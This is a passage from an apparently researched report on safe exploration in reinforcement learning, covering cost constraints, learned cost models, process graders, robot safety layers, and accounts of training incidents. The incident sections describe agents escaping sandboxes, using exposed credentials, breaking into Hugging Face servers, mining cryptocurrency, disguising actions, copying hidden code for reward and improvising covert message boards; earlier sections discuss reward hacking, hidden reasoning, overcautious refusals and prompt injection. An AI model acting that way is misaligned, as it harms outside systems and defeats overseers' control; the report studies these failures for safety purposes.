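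*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) standardizes reward and cost separately, then combines them. In the same group, the cheat's advantage is about 3.9 × (1 − λ), which is +1.9 when λ is 0.5 and −1.9 when λ is 1.5. The paper found that keeping λ's influence proportional in this way made learning more stable. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same approach to train robot policies inside a learned simulation.

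This method typically counts how often a behavior occurs, so the limit is a rate. A rate is easy to understand and set, but like Safety Gym's costs, it does not reflect severity unless the developer sets separate limits for worse harms.

### Accidents before the limit takes hold

The multiplier responds only after an agent has tried something harmful. If each batch in the earlier example has 1,000 rollouts, the first three batches contain 160 destructive rollouts, compared with 60 if the agent had stayed exactly at the limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee the safety of any single attempt, and that sampling errors can push even the average over the limit.

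Rare, severe accidents cause a different problem. Suppose the developer scores costs by severity, and each rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident with a cost of 10,000. Such accidents add 0.01 to the expected cost per rollout, which fits within a limit of 0.02. Most batches contain none, so neither the penalty weight λ nor the policy responds to them. If one occurs in a batch of 1,000 rollouts, it raises that batch's average cost by 10, and λ jumps from 1.5 to about 101. Each harmless batch then lowers λ by only 0.2, so λ takes about 500 batches to return to 1.5. In the meantime, an ordinary mistake with a cost of 1 carries a penalty of up to 101, and the agent may learn to attempt very little. Capping λ, as RePO does, would limit this overreaction but would also weaken the response to a real catastrophe.

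Updating the multiplier more often doesn't remove the delay. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps adjusting the multiplier while an agent is in use, without changing the network's weights. This could restrain an agent that explores within a single long task. But the method relies on costs that have already occurred, so it can't prevent a first accident, although it can make a second less likely.

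Unlike Safety Gym's programmed costs, a cost model can learn about harm from labeled examples before the agent acts. An operator could use it to score each proposed command and block the dangerous ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends placing safety filters, sandboxes or human approval between an agent's proposal and the use of any high-risk tool. A cost model used this way can prevent a first accident, but the filter provides the protection, not the Lagrangian constraint.

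Blocking also requires a model that can predict harm. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* used a pretrained model to score how unsafe a simulated environment appeared in images. The scores made the trained agent safer but did not predict violations, because each score described the situation after an action, when it was too late to block that action.

### Exploiting the cost model

A cost model can make mistakes, and training rewards an agent for finding them. Suppose a destructive shortcut comes in two forms, each earning a reward of 1, and the cost model recognizes only one. With a penalty of 1.5, the recognized form has a net reward of −0.5, while the unrecognized form still earns 1. Training therefore removes the recognized form and reinforces the other. The measured cost falls to zero, the penalty falls with it, and training looks successful to the developer.

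Learned cost models make mistakes often enough to matter. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 96% accuracy in the first round but only about 85% in the later ones. Peng and colleagues had to scale their reward and cost terms carefully, partly to keep the language model from producing meaningless text that both scoring models might rate well.

An agent can also lower its cost by doing less. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes overly cautious refusals among its examples of exploited reward models. An agent that refuses every task causes no exploration accidents but is useless, so the reward has to be strong enough to keep it attempting tasks.

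Developers can respond by keeping the cost model up to date. Dai and colleagues collected new labels in every round from the latest model's own answers, so that the cost model could learn about exploits the language model had begun to use. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for exploits deliberately. They train one model to fool a reward model and another, the auditor, to detect this from the reward model's internal activity. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers. In their tests, this reduced flattery, padding and cheating on code while preserving or improving performance. The same technique might protect a cost model, but they tested it on reward models.

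*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes treating reward hacking as the cost. Its method estimates how much of a model's reward comes from exploits and raises the penalty whenever that amount exceeds a limit. This estimate is also learned, so an agent may be able to exploit its errors too.

### From harmful text to harmful actions

Safe RLHF's labels concern what a model says in a single exchange. None of its 14 categories covers deleting someone's files or stopping other people's processes. The text of a command such as "rm -r data" doesn't show what it will destroy.

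*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether good behavior in text carries over to actions. Models received the same prompts and rules with and without working tools. Some models that followed the rules in text broke them when they had tools, and some devised multi-step ways around the limits. A cost model trained only on the text versions would have had few examples of violations to learn from.

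An agent's final message can also look harmless when an intermediate step was risky, such as gaining extra permissions or secretly sending data out (*TRACE*, 2026). A cost model for agents therefore needs to evaluate the whole rollout. *ATBench* (2026) tests how well models can do this, using complete records of user requests, tool calls and results. Each record is labeled safe or unsafe as a whole, with no labels for individual steps. These labels could train a cost model to recognize a bad rollout, but they wouldn't show which command caused the harm.

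Researchers have begun to train agents on judgments of whole rollouts, but they mostly include these judgments in the reward. In *ToolHazard* (2026), an attacker hides instructions in the agent's environment, such as in a file the agent will read. Programs check the results, and the agent's reward is its score on the user's task minus its score on the attacker's. If both scores are 0 or 1, an agent that completes both tasks earns 0, the same as an agent that does nothing. A constraint that raised the penalty for obeying the attacker would give the first agent a lower reward than the second.

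Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, have an agent propose repairs to its own failed rollouts. Automated checkers score each repair for security, usefulness, unnecessary refusal and whether the rollout is valid, and training uses the repairs that balance these best. Compared with strong alternatives, this method reduced successful attacks by 33.5% and compliance with harmful requests by 82.6%. These results are encouraging for known types of misuse, but they don't show how the agent behaves when a well-meaning user's task turns out to be impossible, which is when agents have tended to look for harmful shortcuts.

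*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* shows that separate safety and helpfulness labels are harder to get for agents than might be expected. The researchers scored 3,888 rollouts on both, but the existing instructions for judging helpfulness in effect defined it as completing the task safely. They had to remove every mention of safety from those instructions to get two distinct scores.

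The closest test of a Lagrangian constraint on an agent comes from medicine. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work through clinical cases in several steps, using either ordinary GRPO or the constrained version. The constrained agent did better on both safety measures and its diagnoses were 11.8 percentage points more accurate, so there was no trade-off between safety and performance in this test. However, the costs came from the benchmark rather than a learned model of harm, and the researchers say that clinically acceptable safety remains out of reach.

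None of these studies uses a learned cost model of software agents' rollouts in a Lagrangian constraint. The pieces exist separately, but no one has tested whether combining them would keep destructive commands rare during a large training run. Agents that operate a computer through its screen may be the hardest case, because a mouse click carries no explicit description of what it does. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) observes that most existing methods rely on structured tools, whose names and arguments make each action's meaning explicit.

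### Grading how an agent did a task

In 2026, OpenAI is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task. Like a cost model, such a grader can lower the score of a rollout that reached the right result by harmful means. But the grade normally feeds into the reward, where enough success may outweigh it, whereas a constraint increases the penalty until the harmful behavior becomes rare enough.

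*LCO* (2026) grades the process with a language model as judge, which reads the task's goal, possible safety constraints and the full record of actions. Its instructions tell it to consider whether the agent used methods that conflict with what people would implicitly expect, "even if those attempts failed or were blocked." Failed attempts matter during exploration because the agent may try again with more skill and succeed. A failed attempt to break into a server may change nothing, so a program that checks only the final state of the machine would give it a cost of zero.

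*AgentBoundary* (2026) combines the two approaches in a test of tool-using agents. It checks the state of the environment after the task and marks a rollout as unsafe if the agent proposed or carried out a forbidden side effect. An agent can't easily fool the environment check with a reassuring explanation, and recording proposals catches attempts that did no damage.

A developer also has to decide whether the grader should see the agent's written reasoning. The reasoning can reveal a harmful intention that the actions leave unclear. But if training penalizes it, the agent may learn to omit the incriminating parts and continue the behavior. Grading only actions and their effects avoids this, and monitors that don't influence the reward can still use the reasoning.

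## Training runs in which agents reached real systems

Much of the evidence about how agents behave in large training runs comes from accidents. The three questions introduced earlier apply to each accident: whether the harmful act was an uncertain attempt, whether training rewarded it, and whether it became more frequent.

The answers depend on whether the accident happened in training or in an evaluation, where the model's weights stay fixed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, but they had behaved in some of the same ways in training weeks earlier.

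### OpenAI's runs from May to July 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. One of these models later led the attack on Hugging Face. Most dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the June 11 date is from a timeline by the blogger Simon Willison.

| Date | Phase | Event |
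|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Training | An agent without the files it needs tries to reach the internet and fails |
| May 12 | Training | An agent leaves the first note for other agents on a shared server |
| May 13 | Training | An agent uses a stranger's credentials to search Hugging Face |
| May 26 | Not stated | Agents get around their isolation and reach the internet |
| June 11 | Training | OpenAI starts training a "highly persistent" model |
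| June 26 | Evaluation | Agents gain administrator rights on the shared server |
| July 8 | Evaluation | Agents start a new message board after OpenAI has cleared the old one |
| July 11–13 | Evaluation | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Evaluation | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters |

In the note of May 12, described earlier, an agent asked for a missing file of protein data. The next day, a second agent in the same training experiment, this one with permission to use the internet, needed the same file. When ordinary searches failed, it guessed that the task had come from Hugging Face and looked there using credentials that a user of the site had accidentally exposed. Neither exploratory act did any obvious damage. In its account of the two rollouts, OpenAI doesn't mention whether either earned a reward.

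Other agents began finding such notes on May 13, and the server gradually became a message board. An agent usually loses what it learned in context when its rollout ends, but the notes stayed on the server, so one agent's discovery could reach agents in later rollouts, or later models, without any change to their weights. According to Willison, the model that OpenAI began training on June 11 could read messages that earlier models had left.

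From then on, a harmful discovery could spread through reward or through the notes, and a rising rate of misbehavior could come from either.

### What the training rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to review the written reasoning and actions in millions of past rollouts. It found the rise in probing mentioned earlier, which it calls "out-of-bounds". Agents had searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected system settings, and tested the limits of their tools. OpenAI's chart of the increase covers only part of one training run.

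Some of the probing succeeded. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original code, using only comparisons between its own outputs and the library's. It found a way to reach the original code, briefly considered whether this was allowed, and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It then copied the code into its answer and received a positive reward.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task in such large runs has an honest solution.

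Unauthorized communication became more serious during the run, though not more frequent overall. It usually began when an agent left a note for its own later use or to test a system, and other agents found the note and inferred that they were not the only ones there.

OpenAI thinks that reinforcing the use of improvised communication channels "likely" made a message board a more obvious idea during the evaluation. It is less confident about probing, saying only that reinforcing it may have contributed to what happened there.

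For the training phase, the answer to all three questions is a qualified yes. The evidence is weakest on whether the reward caused the increase. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on what agents write in their reasoning, so a model that came to describe its plans more openly would appear to probe more even if its behavior hadn't changed. OpenAI had also tuned the monitors after the incident to recognize the behavior seen in it. That should help them find more of it, but it wouldn't by itself produce a rise within one run.

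### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, after clearing the server. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, where each agent had to retrieve a hidden string by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Some had enough computing budget to run for days.

The incident's main message board began with another request for help, according to a history that Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, reconstructed with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. On July 8, an agent found that it could leave traces on the server that other agents would see. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it posted a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages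 and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a guess at the low end of "tens of thousands", about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. An average over all the agents would therefore have greatly understated how likely the model was to join the attack after hours on the board.

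The investigators traced how a single discovery spread. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and a first way into the company's systems early the next morning. Another agent repeated the method and posted it. Before this, about 20% of the agents on the board had been taking part in activity against Hugging Face, and the share rose above 90% during the day.

By July 13, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. On the way, they had used other outside services, including an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

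Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. In a separate test that day, a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights. The earlier agents' activity had made this break-in easier, though they were not working with the model.

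The break-in became much more frequent even though training did not reward it, because agents copied what they read on the board. An evaluation can therefore make a rare discovery more common without any training, if the agents have somewhere to record it.

An evaluation can also influence later training if a developer trains on records from it or uses the model to generate training data. The investigators did not examine whether this research model would have contributed to OpenAI's products in that way. OpenAI has since stopped all training and use of the model and locked away its weights.

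### Impossible tasks and experiments for the group

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. According to Greenblatt and his colleagues, the people who built ExploitGym estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. Even 30% would be about 269 tasks, 71 more than the models had failed to solve. Either the estimate is too high or models had got the right answers to some of these tasks by an unintended route. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer.

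OpenAI also varied how much reasoning agents could do, in some cases far beyond what its products allow, and found that agents that could reason more were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the board. A safety test with short attempts could miss this behavior entirely.

Some agents also ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts. For example, some volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an altered, easier version would replace it. If it didn't, they had almost certainly failed their task. Other agents looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

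This is exploration in a very pure form, since the agent gave up its own chance of success to learn something for others. It also counts against the view that the agents merely did what reward had taught them, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to volunteer. The investigators found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and one OpenAI researcher pointed out to them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. Reward for permitted teamwork could have produced that inclination, but the investigation did not examine whether it did.

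### The agents that declined, and the missing gain

Some agents refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical, and others refused particular tactics. One agent suggested writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the rest to object. Another told it not to contact a real person without explicit consent. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

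About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, so one agent could join and another refuse without having different weights. The difference could depend on what each agent had read and on randomness in how it chose its actions. One agent recognized that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued.

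Refusals offer limited protection when so many agents are running. In this attack, a single agent found the first way in. Fewer than 54 of the 533 established agents stayed out, and if the proportions had been reversed, about 53 would still have taken part.

The effort did not improve scores. Agents had worked out the correct answers to their tasks within hours of starting the board. They kept going because they had read about the test online and expected a grader to reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers immediately and passed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked.

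If this had been training, the same grader would have given full reward to an agent that attacked Hugging Face and then submitted the answer it already had. When reward depends only on the final answer, training strengthens everything in the rollout, including an attack that contributed nothing to that answer.

### What the investigators could check

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI gave them a copy of the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents with their full written reasoning. To check how complete the records were, the investigators chose 100 board messages at random and searched the records for the action in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity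 on the board between July 7 and July 13.

The counts of 1,200 and 700 agents come from outside investigators working with OpenAI's data. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't query the main model, which the company had deactivated, so they couldn't, for example, rerun the test with a changed prompt to see whether the model behaved differently. OpenAI had the right to remove nonpublic information from the published report and limited how much raw reasoning the report could quote. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where they note otherwise.

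The records were open to doubt because about 7% contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised. All the disguised actions that the investigators found were small tests, but more skillfully disguised ones would have been harder to notice. The records were also far too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing malicious behavior too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

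The investigation's largest gap is that its agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The evidence that exploration turned into habit, including the rising rates and the rewarded probing, therefore comes only from OpenAI.

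### Alibaba's ROME

In an earlier case, the agent was much weaker and, as far as its developers report, nothing had blocked its task. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, describes the case and the agent, an open model called ROME that they trained on more than a million rollouts to write code and use a command line. ROME completed about a quarter of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

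Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred over several runs, and the researchers compared their times with the reinforcement learning records. The traffic consistently matched rollouts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

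In the most striking instance, the agent connected to an outside address in a way that can weaken supervisors' control over a machine. It also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for either action, and neither was necessary for the tasks. The harms listed in the paper are mostly financial and legal: lost computing time, higher costs and exposure to liability.

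It is hard to tell whether this was exploration, because the researchers describe what the agent did but quote none of its reasoning. The agent may have been trying things out or continuing a pattern from its training text. Mining could hardly have helped the agent pass a coding test, but it could still have received credit in rollouts that succeeded for other reasons. The researchers don't mention the rewards for the rollouts that included mining.

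The researchers say that the violations recurred intermittently, with no clear pattern over time. If training had been steadily strengthening the behavior, it should have become more common. The lack of a clear pattern is slight evidence against reward as the cause, although the team attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning and calls it an "instrumental side effect" of tool use. Testing the starting policy on the same tasks, before any reinforcement learning, would have helped identify the source. If it had mined just as often, the prior would be the more likely source.

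The case is stronger evidence about detection, because the first sign of trouble came from the cloud service's firewall rather than the team's training metrics. The paper also describes a sandbox system designed to restrict each agent's network access and contain its failures, but the researchers don't say which restrictions were in force during the incident. Afterward, they built training tasks with hidden temptations to act unsafely, along with examples of agents completing such tasks safely. They give no figures on whether the unwanted behavior then stopped, and all the evidence comes from their own logs.

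### Posts on a dormant wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers discovered a case at OpenAI that the company had not made public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes their report that agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". They also wrote about a thousand posts on other sites.

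The agents were answering timed rounds of questions that required looking things up on the web. They left answers and links for one another, and some tried to predict which questions would come next. They first posted successfully on May 24, 12 days after the first note on OpenAI's server. A moderator began deleting the pages in June, and agents responded by making backup copies. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from what Willison calls "one last flurry" on July 1 and 2.

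That is an average of almost 600 posts a day for a month, so the behavior became more frequent, but it is less clear why. An agent that found a page of answers could add to it even if reward had never reinforced doing so, as on the server. According to the technology site tbreak, the researchers' report does not establish which training or evaluation task the agents were doing. If it was training and correct answers earned reward, the training would have reinforced using the wiki. If it was an evaluation, the behavior could have continued only because later agents found the pages. The first agent to post probably did so without knowing whether anyone would read it, but the agents' reasoning isn't public.

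Agents started using two unrelated systems as message boards within two weeks of each other, which suggests a general tendency more than a single lucky discovery. Several OpenAI researchers similarly told Greenblatt and his colleagues that the models involved had been improvising message boards of several kinds since at least May.

The direct harm was small, mainly a cluttered site and a moderator's wasted time. The greater concern was that OpenAI had known and not said so publicly. The company said it had historically treated misalignment as a matter for research publications, and promised a framework for disclosing such cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to ask about similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

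Unlike METR and Redwood, the outsiders in this case needed no permission to investigate, but they could not see the agents' reasoning or rewards. They could count posts, trace network addresses and read even deleted pages, which the wiki's edit history preserved. The method also spread easily. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how, within hours of the report, an independent researcher had given its data to his own AI agent and begun finding more sites. Such searches can find only what agents leave in public, so they would have missed the notes on OpenAI's internal server.

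### The run of September 20

OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring on August 18, after a two-week pause in training, but isolation failed again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent working on an information-search task, without permission to use the internet, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot.

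OpenAI said the incident had "exposed a gap" in its network restrictions. It again paused training of its most advanced models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried further to break its own defenses. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, said that all use of the most capable models would remain suspended in the meantime.

This appears to have been a small exploratory act of the same type as the May 12 note. The agent lacked one source of information and looked for another, presumably without knowing whether it would get an answer. It is unclear whether the agent was rewarded, because Kahn writes that OpenAI was both "training and evaluating" the model and refers to the agent as undergoing tests. If the rollout was part of training and the chatbot's answer was correct, an ordinary grader would have rewarded the rollout. But because the most capable models were stopped,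 the behavior could not become more frequent in them, at least for the time being.

That makes the September pause a better response than the one in May, when the runs continued after a team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The September pause came after a single known incident that had done little apparent harm. By then, OpenAI had also told its staff to pause any activity that sets off the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

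OpenAI may not have found every incident by the time of the pause. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI did not reply when Kahn asked about this.

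## Robots that learn by trial from pretrained policies

Robots are a hard test of the claim that pretraining makes exploration safer, because a glass that a robot drops during training can't be restored like a database that an agent deletes in a sandbox. Unlike the flailing factory arm in OpenAI's Safety Gym example, newer robots begin by imitating people, so their first attempts already resemble the task. Experiments on real robots mostly count completed tasks, so it is hard to say how much damage this prevents.

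### Why imitation is not enough

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its core is Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter Google model already trained on images and text. The company added an 860-million-parameter network called the action expert and trained the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Given the instruction "make me an espresso", the model first writes out the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup". The action expert then refines random numbers into a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, which the robot follows at 50 per second.

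Demonstrations mostly show tasks going well, so a robot that slips can end up in a position no demonstrator was ever in, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Suppose a policy has a one-in-1,000 chance of slipping at each step and never recovers. On average, it spends about five steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. Practice lets the robot make its own mistakes and learn to correct them. It can also make the robot faster than its demonstrators, which imitation doesn't train it to be.

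A policy trained on safe demonstrations can still act unsafely. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open robot policy called Octo on safe demonstrations of air hockey. On a physical arm, the policy broke limits meant to keep the arm from hitting the table, and the violations grew as fine-tuning continued. The fine-tuning used no reward, so reinforcement learning can't explain the change.

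### One round of practice

Amin and colleagues first fine-tune their policy on demonstrations of a single task, such as folding laundry. They then repeat four steps, in a method they call RECAP:

1. The robot attempts the task many times with its current policy.
2. During some attempts, an expert watches and can take over by remote control, to prevent a serious failure or show the robot how to recover.
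3. People mark each attempt as a success or failure. A second network, the value function, learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain before success.
4. The researchers retrain the policy on all the data collected so far, with each action labeled as good or bad according to the value function.

The value function makes it possible to score each movement from a single rating of the whole attempt. Suppose it predicts that 3,000 steps remain. If it predicts 2,900 after another 50 steps, the robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, so those actions have an advantage of +50. If the robot instead drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 3,400, the advantage is −450. The researchers train the policy with the words "Advantage: positive" attached to actions above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" attached to most others. They mark every human correction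 as positive. When the robot goes back to work, they give it the positive label, which prompts the kind of action that went well before.

Four robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts, together making 300 attempts per round without human corrections. For box assembly, each round had 600 attempts without human help and 360 with human interventions. Amin and colleagues report attempts rather than hours, but if no attempt ran past the time limit for success, two rounds took at most about 33 robot-hours for the clothes and 320 for the boxes.

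One round of practice raised the success rate on shirts and shorts above 90%, and after two rounds the robots folded 50% more items per hour. The success rate for folding and labeling boxes reached about 90%. For espresso and more varied laundry, practice roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, the starting policy often failed to leave a shirt's collar facing up, and two rounds of 600 attempts brought success to 97%. The trained robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, but it was not practicing during that run.

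Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as "largely greedy". It relies on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find new approaches, which they consider reasonable when the policy already behaves sensibly. The main safety benefit of starting from a pretrained policy is probably that the robot can improve without trying extreme actions. They also start each round of training from the original pretrained model, because this helped prevent drift. This anchors the policy more firmly than a KL reference that changes every round, although the model still learns from all the accumulated attempts.

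Other features of the method could make accidents worse. The reward penalizes every step, so practice favors faster movement. Amin and colleagues also warn that favoring high-advantage actions too strongly can make the robot's behavior aggressive. The reward accounts for harm only if the success criteria include it. For example, spilling the coffee counts as a failure, but the stated criteria for laundry cover folding, stacking and time, so a robot could scrape the table and still succeed.

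### Practice without human takeover

Human supervision is expensive. In *FORCE*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a real Franka arm, a common research robot, without a human ever taking control. Its average success rate across six tasks, including inserting a USB plug and opening a drawer, rose from 48.3% to 98.3%.

Work by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a pretrained robot may be especially unsafe when practice begins. Its value function has learned only from demonstrations, and the training method deliberately makes it underestimate anything else. New experience can then look misleadingly good, and the policy may abandon behavior that worked. Their remedy is to run the policy for a small batch of attempts and recalibrate the value function before the main practice begins. In simulation, performance fell immediately without this step. They warn that unreliable estimates on real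 hardware can cause "dangerous, erratic robot motions".

FORCE also filters out actions that the value function rates below average, but only from what the policy learns from, so the robot can still make a bad movement. Zhang and colleagues describe the exploration as safe, but for the real arm they report success rates and step counts, not collisions.

### Collisions as a cost

SafeVLA (2025) applies the Lagrangian method described earlier to VLA policies. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared it with training for reward alone on simulated household tasks. When the robot only had to navigate, SafeVLA cut the average safety cost per episode from 13.2 to 1.82. When the robot also had to fetch an object, it fell only from 14.1 to 8.98.

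The constraint also raised the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal without a violation, from 45% to 59% in navigation and from 15% to 34% in fetching. About two-thirds of the fetching episodes still ended in failure or included a violation.

### A layer that changes unsafe actions

A safety layer leaves the policy as it is and changes its actions before the robot carries them out. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), a longer paper by Tölle and colleagues, explains how their layer, ATACOM, does this. An engineer writes each limit as a function that must not rise above zero. For a table, this could be the height of the table minus the height of the robot's hand. The layer then calculates

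**safe action = drift term + error term + B × requested action**

The matrix B depends on the robot's position and adjusts the commanded movement to keep the robot within the limits. If the policy commands the hand to move sideways and down when it is high above the table, both parts of the movement pass almost unchanged. Close to the surface, the sideways part still passes, but the downward part shrinks toward zero. The drift term compensates for changes that would happen without a command, and the error term pushes the robot back if a disturbance carries it over a limit. The layer can make these corrections 60 times a second even if the policy chooses only 15 actions a second.

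Tölle and colleagues tested the layer on a real Franka arm that had to put fruit and balls into a box. They fine-tuned π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, on 300 demonstrations. Without the layer, the robot frequently hit the table in the easiest task and often knocked over obstacles in the other two. With the layer, all its movements stayed within the limits. Success was similar on average, and the time to finish rose from 23 to 25 seconds. The layer improved success in the easiest task, because hitting the table had been spoiling the robot's grip.

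The guarantee requires a model of how the robot moves and an exact formula for every limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) acknowledges that an accurate model of a robot's dynamics can be hard to obtain. For the Franka tests, the researchers drew the boxes around obstacles themselves. Geometric limits also can't express every danger, since a robot could squeeze a cup until it broke without crossing any of them.

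The arm in these tests had finished training, but a layer could also protect a robot while it explores. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts ATACOM for this purpose and tests it on three simulated tasks. The layer would probably reduce performance somewhat. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an air hockey robot with a related layer scored less than robots trained by Lagrangian methods, because it could not safely strike pucks near the edge of the table. The other robots learned to hit those pucks by sacrificing safety. A layer that blocks such shots during training also prevents reward from reinforcing them.

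### Practice inside a video model

*SafeDojo* has the policy practice entirely in generated video instead of on the robot. The researchers adapted a pretrained video generator, Wan 2.2, to take the current image and a plan of eight small movements and predict the next eight frames. One network estimates from the frames whether the task is going well, and another predicts the chance of a collision at each step. The danger score for an attempt is the average collision chance over its 16 most dangerous steps, so a long stretch of safe movement doesn't hide a brief collision. Training then uses the Lagrangian form of GRPO described earlier.

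The system needs examples of collisions, but they all come from a conventional simulator. The researchers collected 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of tasks, half with collisions. To adapt the system to real robots, they added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

They tested the trained policies in simulation, with an obstacle close to the target object, and on real Franka arms, with a box in the robot's path. Each method had ten trials on the real arms for each of five tasks. The collision column shows the average of the published rates for 16 simulated tasks.

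| Method | Simulation: completed | Simulation: collided | Real arms: completed | Real arms: completed without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 36.1% | 20% | 10% |
| Imitation with a safety filter (AEGIS) | 32.4% | 18.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Reward only (PPO) | 54.1% | 38.6% | 36% | 14% |
| Reward only, in a video model (WMPO) | 60.6% | 35.6% | 52% | 18% |
| Reward only, in a video model (WoVR) | 50.6% | 40.5% | 66% | 22% |
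| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 28.8% | 40% | 36% |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5% | 27.3% | 76% | 70% |

In simulation, practicing for reward alone hardly changed how often the robot collided. The two methods with a safety constraint had collisions in 20% to 25% fewer episodes than imitation did. The safety filter prevented more collisions than either, but it also kept the robot from finishing many tasks.

On the real arms, a robot could become more capable and still often touch the box. WoVR completed 33 of its 50 trials but touched the box in 22 of those. *SafeDojo* completed 38 and touched the box in three. These figures leave out any contacts in the failed trials.

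With 50 trials per method, the gap between 70% and 36% on real arms is unlikely to be due to chance, but the advantage over SafeVLA may depend on the setting. In simulations with obstacles in new places, *SafeDojo* completed 49.6% of episodes without contact and SafeVLA 49.5%, a difference of one episode in 800. *SafeDojo* treats every contact alike, whether the robot brushes the box or strikes it hard. Errors in the generated video can also build up over a long task.

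### Learning where recovery is still possible

A collision can become unavoidable before a robot touches anything. Suppose an arm moves toward a glass at 1 meter per second and can decelerate at up to 5 meters per second squared, so it needs 10 centimeters to stop. At 8 centimeters from the glass, with no room to turn aside, it can no longer avoid the collision, but a cost function that counts only contact would still be zero.

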